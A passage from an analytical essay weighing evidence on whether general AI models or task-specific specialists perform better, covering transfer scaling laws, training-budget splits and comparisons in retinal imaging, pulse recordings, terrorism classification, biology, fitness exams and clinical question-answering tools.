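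Pretraining is still useful at the crossing point, where it doubles the effective data. The formula can't show where it stops being useful, because *D_T* is always positive, but the experiments reached that point for small models. With more than 100 million characters of Python, models with a million parameters did better when trained from scratch. Small pretrained models failed to catch up even with 10 or 100 times the Python they should have needed. Hernandez and colleagues call this "ossification" and suggest that pretraining can leave parameters in a state where they absorb new information badly. They didn't test whether better tuning would fix it, and they thought large models might behave differently.

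At the size of GPT-3, the crossing point would be about 27 billion characters, more than the 22 billion in the paper's entire Python dataset. This figure is speculative because it extrapolates the formula by another two orders of magnitude in model size. But if the crossing point does rise with model size, data that is plentiful for a small specialist model can be scarce for a large one, and fewer tasks will count as rich in data as models grow. Ngo's first premise would still hold, since direct training would work as well as before, but developers would have less reason to train on the task alone.

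Pretraining on a mix of text and other code, instead of text alone, raises *k* to 210,000 and lowers α to 0.096. For a model with 100 million parameters, this makes *D_T* almost four times as large at 300,000 characters of Python and roughly doubles the crossing point, to 1.8 billion characters. Hernandez and colleagues had expected a larger gain from data so similar to Python, and concluded that training entirely on the task's own data is valuable where possible.

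Most of the measured transfer probably came from the text itself, not from Python hidden in it. To check this, the researchers added a known amount of Python, 0.3%, to the pretraining data. If hidden Python had explained the result, the effective data should have doubled, but it rose 4.5-fold. The researchers tested only one kind of network and one target, and no reinforcement learning, so their constants may be quite wrong for tasks learned by practice. Images, radio signals and robots also need their own experiments.

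### When one model can match every specialist

With unlimited data, a specialist might still have an advantage if breadth itself made a model worse. Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, examines this for models that predict the next word. Such a model treats some situations as different and others as the same. If it treats two diseases as the same when their descriptions continue differently, it predicts less well than it could. Even a perfect model has some loss, because text is partly random. Dalla Riva calls any loss above that minimum "excess loss" and proves that it is zero exactly when the model distinguishes all the situations that the training text distinguishes.

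The theorem applies to an even mix of several tasks. If a generalist has zero excess loss on the mix, it has zero excess loss on every task, so no specialist can beat it on any of them. A specialist that treats different situations as the same will do strictly worse than the generalist on any other task that distinguishes them.

The conclusion depends mainly on the assumption of zero excess loss. Excess loss can't be negative, so if its average across tasks is zero, it must be zero on every task. But a small positive average could come entirely from one task. With 100 tasks and an average excess of 0.01, one task could have an excess of 1 and the rest none, and a specialist in that task could easily outperform the general model on it.

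A model with too little capacity cannot reach zero excess loss. Suppose a specialist has to distinguish 16 equally common kinds of situation, which takes four bits of information, while a generalist has to distinguish 1,024, which takes ten. A model that can carry only eight bits could be a perfect specialist but not a perfect generalist. Dalla Riva points out that the number of bits required depends on the tasks rather than the model. A larger model may therefore help, while broader training data may raise the requirement.

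He also works out which distinctions a model would drop if training penalised it by an amount *c* for each bit it carried. It would keep a distinction only if doing so improved its predictions, on average, by more than *c* times the bits required. Suppose that telling two equally common diseases apart improves predictions by one bit, but only in one context in a thousand. Averaged over everything a generalist reads, the gain is 0.001 bits, so the generalist drops the distinction if *c* is above 0.001. A specialist that reads only the relevant contexts keeps it for any *c* below 1.

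If real training behaves like this, a generalist that is too small will fail first on rare subjects, where a specialist also has the least data to learn from. Dalla Riva tested his theory on very small language models, using texts such as *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* in several languages, and presents his predictions for large systems as hypotheses.

The theorem assumes fixed parameters, so it doesn't cover a generalist that a developer fine-tunes separately for each task. It also assumes that the model makes the best possible use of every distinction it keeps. Most importantly, it describes the outcome once learning is complete, so it is relevant to which approach is eventually best, but barely relevant to Ngo's claim about which succeeds first.

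### How varied the earlier training must be

A generalist that runs a company will face tasks that were not in its training. Researchers have used problems simple enough to analyse to study how much variety in training prepares a model for this. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023), every task is a hidden linear rule. The model reads some inputs with their outputs and must predict the output for another input without any change to its parameters. After pretraining on up to about 64 different rules, it did as well as possible on those rules but couldn't solve new ones, behaving as though every problem came from the rules it had been trained on. When the number of pretraining rules rose above a certain threshold, it began to solve new ones.

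When every training task uses a rule from a fixed list, a model predicts most accurately by assuming that the next rule is also on the list. A model that generalises to new rules gives up some accuracy on the training tasks, so a developer who looked only at performance on those tasks might prefer a model that had memorised the list.

*Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* (2024) derived the change mathematically for a simplified model. The change happens when the number of different rules reaches the number of input features, so a problem with 1,000 features needs about 1,000 rules, far fewer than the general bounds require. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) found that the change still happens when some kinds of rule are more common than others, and that it happens at the same point whichever rules the test uses.

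A model can train on many tasks and still fail on new ones if the training tasks are too similar. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) treats each linear rule as a direction in space. The models trained on rules within a certain angle of one direction and were tested on rules close to the opposite direction. They did badly on the test until that angle reached about 120 degrees, regardless of how many dimensions the space had. At smaller angles, they learned a specialised solution that worked only near the rules they had seen.

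These results give Ngo's fourth premise some support, since they show that a model can learn a general method from varied tasks and apply it to new ones without further training. They also suggest that his simulated world would have to be varied in the right ways, not just large. But the new tasks in these studies are still linear rules, while an AI that moves from a simulated world to a company faces problems of a different kind. We therefore can't use the threshold of 1,000 rules to estimate how many kinds of work would prepare a model to be a CEO.

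### Dividing a fixed budget

Hernandez and colleagues found that fine-tuning usually takes less computation than training from scratch when task data is scarce, but they left out the cost of pretraining. That's reasonable for someone who can use an existing model. A developer who pays for both stages has to decide how to divide the money. *Compute-Optimal Pretrain--Fine-tune in Ridge Gradient Descent* (2026) sets out the problem in its simplest form. If *k* steps of pretraining cost *c_p* each and ℓ steps of fine-tuning cost *c_f* each, the developer chooses *k* and ℓ so that

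*c_p* · *k* + *c_f* · ℓ = *B*

where *B* is the total budget. The best time to switch from one stage to the other then depends on the prices as well as on how similar the two kinds of data are.

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) estimated how best to divide computation between pretraining and reinforcement learning. The best share for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to about 28% for one with 680 million. Pretraining therefore took most of the computation throughout, but reinforcement learning became more valuable as total computation grew. The researchers restrict their extrapolation to the range of computation they observed, and frontier models are far outside that range.

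*Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains* (2026) divides a training budget between pretraining and continued training on specialised fields, counting each token of continued training 16 times as heavily as a pretraining token. The best division changed smoothly with model size. Results from models with 100 million to 1.3 billion parameters closely predicted the best division for a model with 2.7 billion, so a developer could find a good division by training smaller models first.

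A developer with extra money for fine-tuning can spend it on a larger pretrained model or on more task data. *Scaling Laws For Data-Constrained Dense Retrieval* (2026) compares the two for systems that search documents by meaning, and estimates that spending the fine-tuning budget on a larger model is about 1.46 times as efficient as spending it on more data. In the Python experiments, when data was scarce, using a model ten times larger helped about as much as training on a hundred times more Python. Neither figure includes the cost of pretraining the larger model, so both overstate the advantage of size if the developer has to pay for that.

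*The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) casts doubt on keeping general and specialised data in separate training stages. Models did consistently better when 1–5% of their pretraining data came from the specialised field than when data from that field was used only in fine-tuning. Mixing also let developers repeat scarce data many more times before the model began to memorise it. Dalla Riva saw a similar effect on a tiny scale. A model trained on no code that contained brackets couldn't tell properly nested code from scrambled code. When a tenth of the training code contained brackets, the model reached almost 60% of the ability it showed when all the code contained them.

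*The Finetuner's Fallacy* compares a one-billion-parameter model pretrained for one field in this way with a general model three times larger that developers only fine-tune. The smaller model costs more to create but less to run. It is hard to classify as task-specific or general, because at least 95% of its pretraining data is general but the developer chose the mixture for a single field. In these studies, the best use of a budget generally includes both broad training and task data.

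### What the mathematics takes as given

Breadth is an input in all of these results. A broader job may have more features, a worse match with other data or more situations to tell apart, each of which would increase the data required. But a developer can't use any of the formulas without values for these quantities, and nobody has measured them for the job of running a company. The theory also can't establish how far that job breaks down into separate parts.

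The amount of task data is also an input, but in practice people decide how much to produce. *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning* considers how to reach a given accuracy at the lowest labelling cost, but it takes prices as given and doesn't consider who would pay them. Suppose that programmers write 2,500 characters of usable code an hour for $50. The 840 million characters at the extrapolated crossing point for a model with 100 million parameters would then cost about $17 million. A software company might well pay that to automate a task worth billions. For a disease with thirty known patients, there may be no buyer, and the number of existing cases would limit the data at any price.

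## Experiments that train specialists and generalists on the same problem

Researchers have used eye scans, pulse recordings, reports of terrorist attacks, biological sequences and fitness exams to run comparisons like the Python experiments. Most of these comparisons keep the task and its data the same and vary what the model learned beforehand. The tasks are all fairly narrow, so the results are more relevant to Ngo's claim about data-rich tasks than to his claim about jobs like the CEO's.

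### Whether training from scratch catches up

The question first came up in image recognition, where researchers usually pretrained a network on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled everyday photographs, and then fine-tuned it for a specific task. *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training* (Kaiming He and colleagues, 2018) found that networks with random starting parameters could match pretrained ones if they trained for long enough. *Transfusion* (Maithra Raghu and colleagues, 2019) reported that ImageNet pretraining did little for accuracy on two large medical imaging tasks. Both results suggested that when task data is plentiful, general pretraining mostly saves time.

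Kataria, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Generalist and Specialist Time-Series Foundation Models for PPG-Based Health Assessment*, tested this idea on pulse recordings from optical sensors like those in smartwatches. They took two general models, MOMENT and Chronos-2, already trained on many kinds of measurements over time, such as weather and traffic. They trained a copy of each on 9.6 million 30-second pulse recordings, then trained a model with the same architecture on the same recordings, starting from random parameters. At intervals they froze the models and fitted a simple predictor to their outputs for 15 measurements, such as heart rate.

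The copies with general pretraining were ahead early on. After 2,000 training steps, MOMENT's pretrained copy was better than its counterpart on about 12 of the 15 measurements, with a median gain of 4.6%, and Chronos-2's was better on 12 of 15, with a median gain of 7.9%. The advantage faded after about 3 million recordings for Chronos-2 and 12 million, including repeats, for MOMENT. By the end of training, the two Chronos-2 copies were level and MOMENT's pretrained copy had only a tiny advantage. But 3 million recordings amount to 25,000 hours, so a hospital with a few hundred hours of data would probably still benefit from the general model.

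Patterns that the general models had already learned and could reuse on pulses may partly explain Chronos-2's head start, but not MOMENT's. Before any training on pulses, MOMENT's outputs were no more useful than those of the same network with random parameters. The median difference in R², the share of variation that a predictor explains, was 0.005, with a 95% interval from −0.001 to 0.017. MOMENT's head start was about the same size as Chronos-2's, but it appeared only once training on pulses had begun. Kataria and colleagues conclude that MOMENT's parameters were a good starting point for learning, even though they held no useful knowledge of pulses. They ran three pairs of copies for MOMENT but only one for Chronos-2, so the Chronos-2 result is less certain.

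Ngo's argument depends on a stronger kind of transfer than this, one that takes little further training. Pretraining helped MOMENT learn pulses faster, but the model still needed a great deal of data to learn them.

General pretraining had a much larger effect in *When Do Domain-Specific Foundation Models Justify Their Cost?* (Isztl, Spitznagel and colleagues, 2025). The paper compares 12 or 13 combinations of network and starting point on each of four retinal-image tasks. On each task, four combinations started from random parameters, six from general pretraining, and the other two or three from RETFound, a model pretrained on retinal images. The table gives the average gain from any kind of pretraining, in percentage points of accuracy, and the best accuracy from general pretraining and from retinal pretraining.

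| Task | Images | Gain from pretraining | Best general model | Best retinal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting cross-sectional scans into eight categories | 24,000 | 5.2 | 97.96% | 97.29% |
| Grading diabetic macular edema | 2,264 | 10.7 | 99.24% | 99.06% |
| Detecting glaucoma | 114,381 | 9.1 | 93.19% | 92.57% |
| Grading diabetic retinopathy | 143,669 | 18.4 | 69.61% | 71.15% |

The average gains are hard to interpret because the pretrained group includes networks that Isztl and colleagues never trained from scratch. Comparisons of the same network with and without pretraining are more reliable, and they also show large gains. On diabetic retinopathy, pretraining raised the accuracy of SwinV2-tiny, a small general-purpose network, from 55.6% to 69.6%, and that of ViT-base, a larger network, from 41.8% to 65.8%.

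These results seem to contradict *Transfusion*, which also used retinal images. The type of network may explain part of the difference. Raghu and colleagues used convolutional networks, which are built on the assumption that nearby pixels belong together. SwinV2-tiny and ViT-base are transformers, which have to learn more of this from data. On macular edema, the one convolutional network that Isztl and colleagues trained both with and without pretraining gained only 4.2 points from pretraining, compared with 20.3 for SwinV2-tiny.

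Short training may also have exaggerated the gain on macular edema. With 2,264 images, 256 images per step and 100 passes through the data, each network received fewer than 900 parameter updates, too few to show that a network trained from scratch could never catch up. This objection doesn't apply to diabetic retinopathy, where the networks received tens of thousands of updates and the gap was larger.

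### General or field-specific pretraining

Developers can often choose between a general pretrained model and one pretrained for their field. On the four retinal tasks, the field-specific model had the highest accuracy only on diabetic retinopathy, the hardest. Isztl and colleagues conclude that retinal pretraining is worthwhile only for difficult tasks of this kind.

The evidence for this is thin. RETFound's lead on retinopathy is only 1.5 points and could come from size, since it has 303 million parameters and SwinV2-tiny has 28 million. The lead also depends on the measure. F1 is a score that balances missed cases against false alarms, with a maximum of 1. By F1, averaged equally over the categories, SwinV2-tiny was slightly ahead on retinopathy (0.702 to 0.700) and RETFound was ahead on glaucoma (0.867 to 0.848). Isztl and colleagues trained each network once and reported the best accuracy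 it reached on the validation images during training, so a difference of a point or two could easily be chance. The experiment does show that a small general model can come very close to a much larger specialist after fine-tuning on the same images.

Specialists did somewhat better than general models on pulse recordings. Kataria and colleagues fine-tuned four general models and four pulse specialists for 23 comparisons, and trained simpler methods from scratch. The specialists had the best result in 10 comparisons, the general models in 7.5 and the simpler methods in 5.5, with ties split. On one dataset, the best specialist estimated heart rate with an average error of 5.9 beats per minute, against 9.0 for the best general model. But a small network with no pretraining gave the best estimates of A1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar.

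The specialists' advantage depended heavily on how much of the model the researchers fine-tuned. In a larger set of 51 tasks, they first froze the pretrained models and trained only a small final layer for each task. A specialist did best on 8 of 11 tasks involving vital signs. When they fine-tuned the whole model, specialists and generalists were almost level on the 45 tasks that required estimating a number, with 22.75 wins to 22.25. Generalists won five of the six classification tasks. Fine-tuning the whole model also raised Chronos-2's accuracy at identifying people from their pulse from 31% to 88%. So a test that freezes the models can make a specialist look much stronger than it would be in practice, if there is enough task data to fine-tune the whole model.

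The most controlled comparison in the study is between MOMENT, a generalist, and MOMENT-PPG, a specialist that Kataria and colleagues trained from scratch on pulse data using MOMENT's training method. Both had 40 million parameters, so only the pretraining data differed. After full fine-tuning, MOMENT-PPG was better at estimating the timing of the heart's electrical signals and how well the heart pumps, while MOMENT was better at estimating blood sugar and cholesterol.

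Kataria and colleagues suggest that specialised pretraining helps most when the pulse directly reflects the quantity being predicted. Heart rhythm clearly affects the shape of the pulse, but they found little information about blood chemistry that a simple predictor could recover. For several groups of stable patients, repeating the last laboratory result was more accurate than any of the models. This qualifies Ngo's first premise, because even millions of recordings don't make a task data-rich in the relevant sense if they contain little information about the answer.

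### Rare categories and difficult distinctions

Among the retinal tasks, pretraining helped most on diabetic retinopathy, which had the most images. If pretraining mainly made up for missing data, it should have helped most on the smallest datasets. Even the severe grade of diabetic retinopathy, at 8% of the total, had almost 12,000 images. The difficulty in that task seems to be telling neighbouring grades apart, and tasks vary in too many ways for the number of images alone to predict the gain.

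Comparing common and rare categories within a single task separates the effects better. *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (Meher, 2026) does this for the Global Terrorism Database, which sorts incidents into nine types of attack. It compares ConfliBERT, a language model pretrained on texts about armed conflict, with Confli-mBERT, a version of the general model ModernBERT that took about four hours to fine-tune on one processor. The training data were 170,623 incidents from before 2017, and the test data were 37,709 later ones. ConfliBERT classified 79.3% of the test incidents correctly and Confli-mBERT 75.5%.

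The table gives the F1 scores for six of the nine categories.

| Type of attack | Training examples | Field-specific model | General model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombing | 83,710 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Assassination | 18,575 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Attack on a facility | 11,111 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Kidnapping | 10,789 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Hostage-taking in a barricaded place | 948 | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| Hijacking | 613 | 0.70 | 0.37 |

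The specialist scored about twice as high on hijackings and barricade incidents, which had fewer than 1,000 examples. The models scored almost the same on bombings, kidnappings and attacks on facilities. The scaling law for transfer would predict a similar pattern, although here the earlier training came from the same field.

Assassinations are the exception, because the specialist had a large advantage on them even though they had more training examples than kidnappings. In Meher's own figures, assassinations made up 7.4% of incidents and had a gap of 18 points in AUC, another measure, which shows how well a model ranks true cases above false ones. This contradicts Meher's claim that AUC gaps of more than 10 points occurred only in categories that made up less than 1% of incidents. The general model often mistook assassinations for armed assaults, probably because reports describe both in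 similar words. Knowledge of the field may therefore help with subtle distinctions as well as with rare categories, which would also fit the result for diabetic retinopathy.

Part of the gap may come from how Meher trained the general model. Meher gave each hijacking about 136 times the weight of a bombing to stop the model from ignoring rare categories. The model then produced many false positives in those categories, and Meher suggests that a different threshold for assigning labels might recover some of the lost performance. The two models also have different architectures, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the pretraining texts.

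Meher also gave several large language models a written instruction and no examples. On a sample of 2,000 incidents, the best, Gemini 3 Flash, got 65.9% right, compared with 75.8% for Confli-mBERT and 79.7% for ConfliBERT. Meher concludes that no model without fine-tuning matched any of the fine-tuned ones. That is true of accuracy, which mostly reflects common categories. But when every category counts equally, Gemini 3 Flash did at least as well (0.602) as Confli-mBERT (0.580), a small model trained on 170,623 incidents.

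These results support Ngo's distinction on a small scale. Task data gave the fine-tuned models a clear lead in common categories, while broad knowledge made up for the lack of task data in rare ones. ConfliBERT, which had both conflict-related pretraining and task data, still scored highest on both measures, with 0.708 when categories counted equally. The language models were fast, cheap ones given only a simple instruction, so stronger models would probably narrow ConfliBERT's lead.

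### Separating breadth from size

A generalist often has many more parameters than the specialist it is compared with, so it may score higher because of its size rather than its broader training. This problem affects a comparison in *Intern-S1-Pro* (Zou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) between the general model of that name, which had extra training in science, and a biology specialist. Both models learned from the same underlying biological data, although Intern-S1-Pro's version had more fluent wording. On 21 tasks, such as predicting a protein's stability from its sequence, the generalist averaged 52.5 and the specialist 39.2, with the generalist ahead on 17.

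Nearly half of this lead comes from two tasks. The generalist scored 78.1 and the specialist 2.6 on predicting how brightly a protein glows, and they scored 72.7 and 19.8 on predicting an enzyme's function. Without these two tasks, the lead shrinks from 13 points to about 8. The score of 2.6 suggests that the specialist hardly learned the task at all, possibly because of a fault in its training rather than its narrowness.

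The specialist was also a fairly weak example of a specialist. He, Ren and colleagues (*Biology-Instructions*, 2024) made it by training Llama 3.1, a general language model with 8 billion parameters, on biological data. Intern-S1-Pro has about a trillion parameters and uses 22 billion of them for each token. Both are therefore general models with additional training in biology, and Intern-S1-Pro is more than 100 times larger. *Biology-Instructions* also describes models that make one kind of prediction at a time and are highly accurate on some of these tasks, but Zou and colleagues leave those out of the biology comparison.

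Other scores on the same benchmark give a rough idea of how much model size contributes. Kimi K2.5, a general model that also has about a trillion parameters, scored 10.7. GPT-5.2 scored 10.2 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 12.0. Assuming that these models had little or no training on the benchmark's tasks, size without the data contributed very little. A model with 8 billion parameters scored 39.2 after training on the data, and Intern-S1-Pro, with both size and data, scored 52.5. The contribution of Intern-S1-Pro's broader training is still unknown. Measuring it would require training a model of the same size on biology alone, or a small model on Intern-S1-Pro's full mixture.

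The large general models probably scored low because biological sequences are so different from ordinary text. He and colleagues found that most language models performed at close to random on these tasks without specialised training. Their own model also stayed close to random on many tasks when they adapted it using only questions and answers, even though they had more than 3 million of them. It did better when they first trained it on raw DNA, RNA and protein sequences. Their method adjusted only a small set of added parameters, which may have made this extra stage more important. But the result suggests that a model can make poor use of even a lot of task data if its earlier training was too remote from the task.

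Training on a broader range of data can also make a model worse at some tasks, though a larger model may be less affected. Zou and colleagues warn that mixing scientific and general data can cause "negative transfer", in which training on one kind of data makes a model worse at the other. To keep the two kinds apart, they put different instructions before each during training. They also cite translation research in which a model for hundreds of language pairs was 90 times larger than a model for one pair. If broad training requires a larger model, comparing models of equal size puts the generalist at a disadvantage, while comparing them at the sizes people build mixes the effect of breadth with the effect of size. The first comparison is better for finding out what breadth does, and the second for deciding which system to use.

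In *Enhancing Fitness Intelligence through Domain-Specific LLM Post-Training*, Zhao, Yang and Jiang (2026) kept model size fixed by testing the same models before and after specialised training. They trained Alibaba's general Qwen3 models on 30 billion tokens of fitness and general text, then on worked examples, and finally with reinforcement learning. They tested the resulting FitOne models on certification exams for exercise physiologists and for strength coaches.

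| Model | Parameters | Exercise physiologist exam | Strength coach exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 8 billion | 51.6 | 69.6 |
| FitOne | 8 billion | 56.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen3 | 32 billion | 69.9 | 78.2 |
| FitOne | 32 billion | 76.4 | 83.7 |

Specialised training raised the smaller model's scores on the two exams by 5.2 and 8.9 points. Switching instead to the general model with four times as many parameters raised them by 18.3 and 8.6 points. Size therefore mattered much more than specialisation on the first exam and about as much on the second. The larger FitOne model also scored higher than six other general models from major developers, but it beat the best of them by only about one point on each exam. Several of the six were lighter versions of their developers' models.

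The gains may not all come from learning about fitness. The smaller model's average on tests of general ability also rose, from 67.9 to 70.8, so the extra training probably improved its reasoning more generally. A fair control would give Qwen3 the same amount of further training without the fitness material. The fitness texts also included guidelines from the American College of Sports Medicine, which sets the physiologist exam, so the scores are weaker evidence of how well the models would coach real people.

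Larger models don't always do better when task data is available. In the pulse experiments, the largest version of a model gave the best result in only about a third of cases, no more often than expected by chance. In the terrorism study, a fine-tuned language model with 8 billion parameters got 72.4% right, less than Confli-mBERT, a model a small fraction of its size. The fitness exams cover a wide range of knowledge that a large model may have acquired in pretraining, whereas estimating heart rate from a pulse probably requires much less knowledge.

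Zhao and colleagues also compared training on the whole field with training on one exam subject at a time. On exercise technique, the original 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 64.1, and fine-tuning it on that subject raised its score to 72.1. FitOne, which was trained on the whole field, scored 79.7 without subject fine-tuning and 83.5 with it. For this subject, training on the whole field raised the score more than training on the subject alone, and combining the two gave the highest score.

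## Comparisons of specialised and general systems in medicine and law

Ngo claimed that task-specific training might automate most of the tasks in medicine and law. Most comparisons so far use exams and single questions, much like the tests of the fitness models, but an AI can pass a medical exam without being able to do any particular task in a hospital. A few comparisons test real tasks, though an AI can do one task well while doctors still do all the others. No comparison so far tests whether an AI can take over most of a doctor's or lawyer's work.

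### Exams and hospital notes

In 2023 the leading specialised medical system was Med-PaLM 2, which Google made by fine-tuning its general language model PaLM 2. *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (Nori, Lee and colleagues at Microsoft, 2023) compared it with GPT-4, OpenAI's general model, on nine multiple-choice tests. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on five of these tests. MedQA has questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam.

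| Test | Med-PaLM 2 | GPT-4 with five examples | GPT-4 with Medprompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 86.5 | 81.4 | 90.2 |
| PubMedQA | 81.8 | 75.2 | 82.0 |
| MedMCQA | 72.3 | 72.4 | 79.1 |
| College medicine | 83.2 | 76.9 | 89.0 |
| Professional medicine | 95.2 | 93.8 | 95.2 |

With five examples in its prompt, GPT-4 scored lower than Med-PaLM 2 on seven of the nine tests. It caught up through Medprompt, a method that searches a set of answered questions for the five most similar to the new one. GPT-4 receives those five, with explanations it generated for them earlier, and reasons through the new question. Medprompt runs this step five times, with the answer options in a different order each time, and picks the most frequent answer.

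Medprompt doesn't change the model's parameters, but it does use task data, because the similar questions come from the training set for the same exam. This makes the result weaker evidence for transfer than it first appears. The result also can't isolate the value of medical fine-tuning, since GPT-4 and PaLM 2 already differed before any such tuning.

GPT-4 may also have seen some of the test questions during pretraining. In earlier work, Nori and colleagues had found no signs of memorisation, and GPT-4 had done similarly well on licensing questions behind a paywall. They accept that this doesn't rule out contamination, and warn that high exam scores don't show that a model would be useful in practice.

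Specialised models did better than general ones on hospital text. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023) tested 12 models on three tasks using notes from patient records, and found that small models pretrained on clinical text matched or beat much larger general ones. In *Large Language Models in the Clinic* (2024), GPT-4 got an F1 score of 71.3 out of 100 on a dataset of disease names, while the best specialised system scored 90.0.

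General models have since overtaken the older specialists on some of this work. The updated version of *ClinicRealm* (2024) tested how well models could predict from clinical notes which patients would die or return to hospital. General models such as DeepSeek-R1, given no examples, did significantly better than GatorTron and similar models, which had been pretrained on clinical notes and then fine-tuned for these predictions. This goes against the idea that a specialist with task data will keep its lead, although the specialists were from a much older generation.

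### Clinical tools against general models

Doctors now use commercial tools that answer clinical questions. The maker of OpenEvidence estimates that 40% of US physicians use it. UpToDate Expert AI is made by Wolters Kluwer, which publishes a widely used medical reference work. Both tools rely heavily on retrieval, in which software finds relevant documents and a language model uses them to write an answer.

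*Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) tested both tools and three general models on 500 MedQA questions and 500 prompts from HealthBench, an OpenAI test that scores answers against criteria agreed by physicians. *Nature Medicine* published a revised version in June 2026 with newer general models. The table compares the original scores with those from the revised version, as reported in TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*.

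| System | MedQA, 2025 | MedQA, 2026 | HealthBench, 2025 | HealthBench, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, then GPT-5.2 | 96.2 | 94.2 | 97.0 | 88.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, then 3.1 Pro | 94.6 | 97.4 | 90.5 | 79.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, then Opus 4.6 | 91.4 | 90.2 | 87.7 | 77.0 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6 | 89.6 | 74.3 | 62.6 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4 | 88.4 | 75.2 | 61.3 |

The general models' lead on MedQA is small. In the 2025 version, OpenEvidence was not significantly worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the difference between the specialised and general systems as groups narrowly missed statistical significance. The lead on HealthBench is much larger. All five HealthBench scores fell in the published version, probably because a panel of three AI models replaced GPT-4.1 as the grader.

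The clinical tools' MedQA scores are identical in both versions. This suggests the researchers kept the tools' 2025 answers and compared them with general models released months later. That would favour the general models, but it can't explain the whole result, because they also led in 2025, when all the systems were of similar age.

Contamination is a more serious problem. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports peer reviewers' objection that general models had trained on the answers to these tests. *Benchmark bickering* (Kucharski) reports that OpenEvidence raised the same objection after publication. The objection may be correct even though the company had itself advertised a perfect score on the US licensing exam.

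In response to the reviewers, the researchers added 100 questions that physicians had asked an AI. Twelve physicians reviewed the answers blind, with three rating each answer. The general models again received the highest ratings, and the two clinical tools did about as well as the AI summaries in Google Search. Leaked exam answers can't explain this result. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who was not involved, told Spichak that this was among the most compelling parts of the study, but that general models have an advantage in such ratings because they are more fluent.

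OpenEvidence demanded a retraction, alleging that the researchers had asked to use its software in a competing product and that the paper appeared after the company refused. Eric Oermann, who led the research, stood by the results and said that the team had disclosed its interests as the journal required. Wolters Kluwer objected to the small sample and the lack of a rigorous clinical standard. According to Darwin Research, Wolters Kluwer also pointed to a recent test of its own tool on more than 1,600 clinical queries.

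*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reached the opposite conclusion the same month. It used 620 questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence. Without knowing which system wrote which answer, 149 physicians compared pairs of answers from OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. Each system's margin was the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost. On accuracy, the margin was +25 points for OpenEvidence, about −2 for both Claude and Gemini, and −21 for GPT-5.5. OpenEvidence had its largest margin, +39, on the quality of its sources.

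Many of the differences were slight. OpenEvidence's accuracy margin fell to about 10 points when only "much better" counted as a win. Physicians rated its answer and GPT-5.5's equally accurate about 40% of the time, even though GPT-5.5 was the weakest general model in this test.

OpenEvidence supplied the study's questions, ran the survey and paid the physicians. Only 149 of the 12,000 physicians it contacted completed the survey. The researchers have no affiliation with the company and planned the statistical analysis in advance. Physicians without an OpenEvidence account still preferred its answers on accuracy by 23 points, compared with 34 among account holders. Physicians also tended to prefer longer answers, and GPT-5.5 usually gave the shorter one, but OpenEvidence led by 17 points even when its answer was shorter.

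General models did better in the *Nature Medicine* study, which took its real questions from a version of ChatGPT for organisations, while OpenEvidence did better in the study by Feng and colleagues, which used questions put to OpenEvidence itself. Doctors may well ask the two tools different questions. Adam Rodman, a physician who studies medical AI, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence for simple lookups such as a drug dose, and a general model for a second opinion on a difficult case.

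The source of the questions can't fully explain the disagreement, because both studies also used HealthBench and still disagreed. On those questions, Feng and colleagues found a 14-point accuracy margin for OpenEvidence, while the *Nature Medicine* study put it at least 14 points behind every general model. The *Nature Medicine* study used AI models to grade the answers, whereas Feng and colleagues used physicians. When Feng and colleagues had AI models repeat the physicians' comparisons, GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, and its rankings tended to run opposite to the physicians'. But the AI judges generally agreed with the physicians about which system was best, so AI grading alone probably didn't reverse the result. Fixed scoring criteria may have contributed, and OpenEvidence may have improved between the tests.

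Both studies are poor tests of Ngo's claim, because the makers of the clinical tools don't publish how they built them. OpenEvidence's advantage may come more from better retrieval and a layout that suits doctors than from training the model on medicine. Feng and colleagues attribute it to "targeted engineering and customization", which could include any of these. All three general models could search the web, but they had little guidance on the kind of answers doctors prefer.

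### What medical training adds to the same model

A more informative comparison is between a general model and a version of the same model given further medical training. The results have varied with the models. In *Large Language Models in the Clinic*, medical models beat Meta's general LLaMA-2 models of the same size on every reasoning test, though not all the medical models were built from LLaMA-2. A year later, *BRIDGE* (2025) found that most medical models did worse than general ones on text from clinical practice. It suggests that this was because developers had started from outdated models and trained them mainly on biomedical research papers, which are quite unlike patient records.

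*Medmarks* (2026) compared medical models, leaving out the most outdated, with their base models. Most had improved, but the evidence for the largest is mixed. Baichuan-M3, which was built on Qwen3, scored slightly lower than Qwen3 on tasks with verifiable answers (0.598 to 0.603) and much higher on open-ended ones (0.568 to 0.516). Its predecessor, Baichuan-M2, beat its own base model by 0.552 to 0.500, but that comparison is less useful because Baichuan-M2 had also learned to reason at length before answering and its base model had not.

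Medical training can even harm a model's grasp of medical language. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) compared versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on two tests of medical jargon. The medically trained version, UltraMedical, did worse on both and was more overconfident about specialised terms. An analysis of the model's internal components suggested that the extra training had made it rely too heavily on a few components that respond to jargon, rather than reorganising its knowledge.

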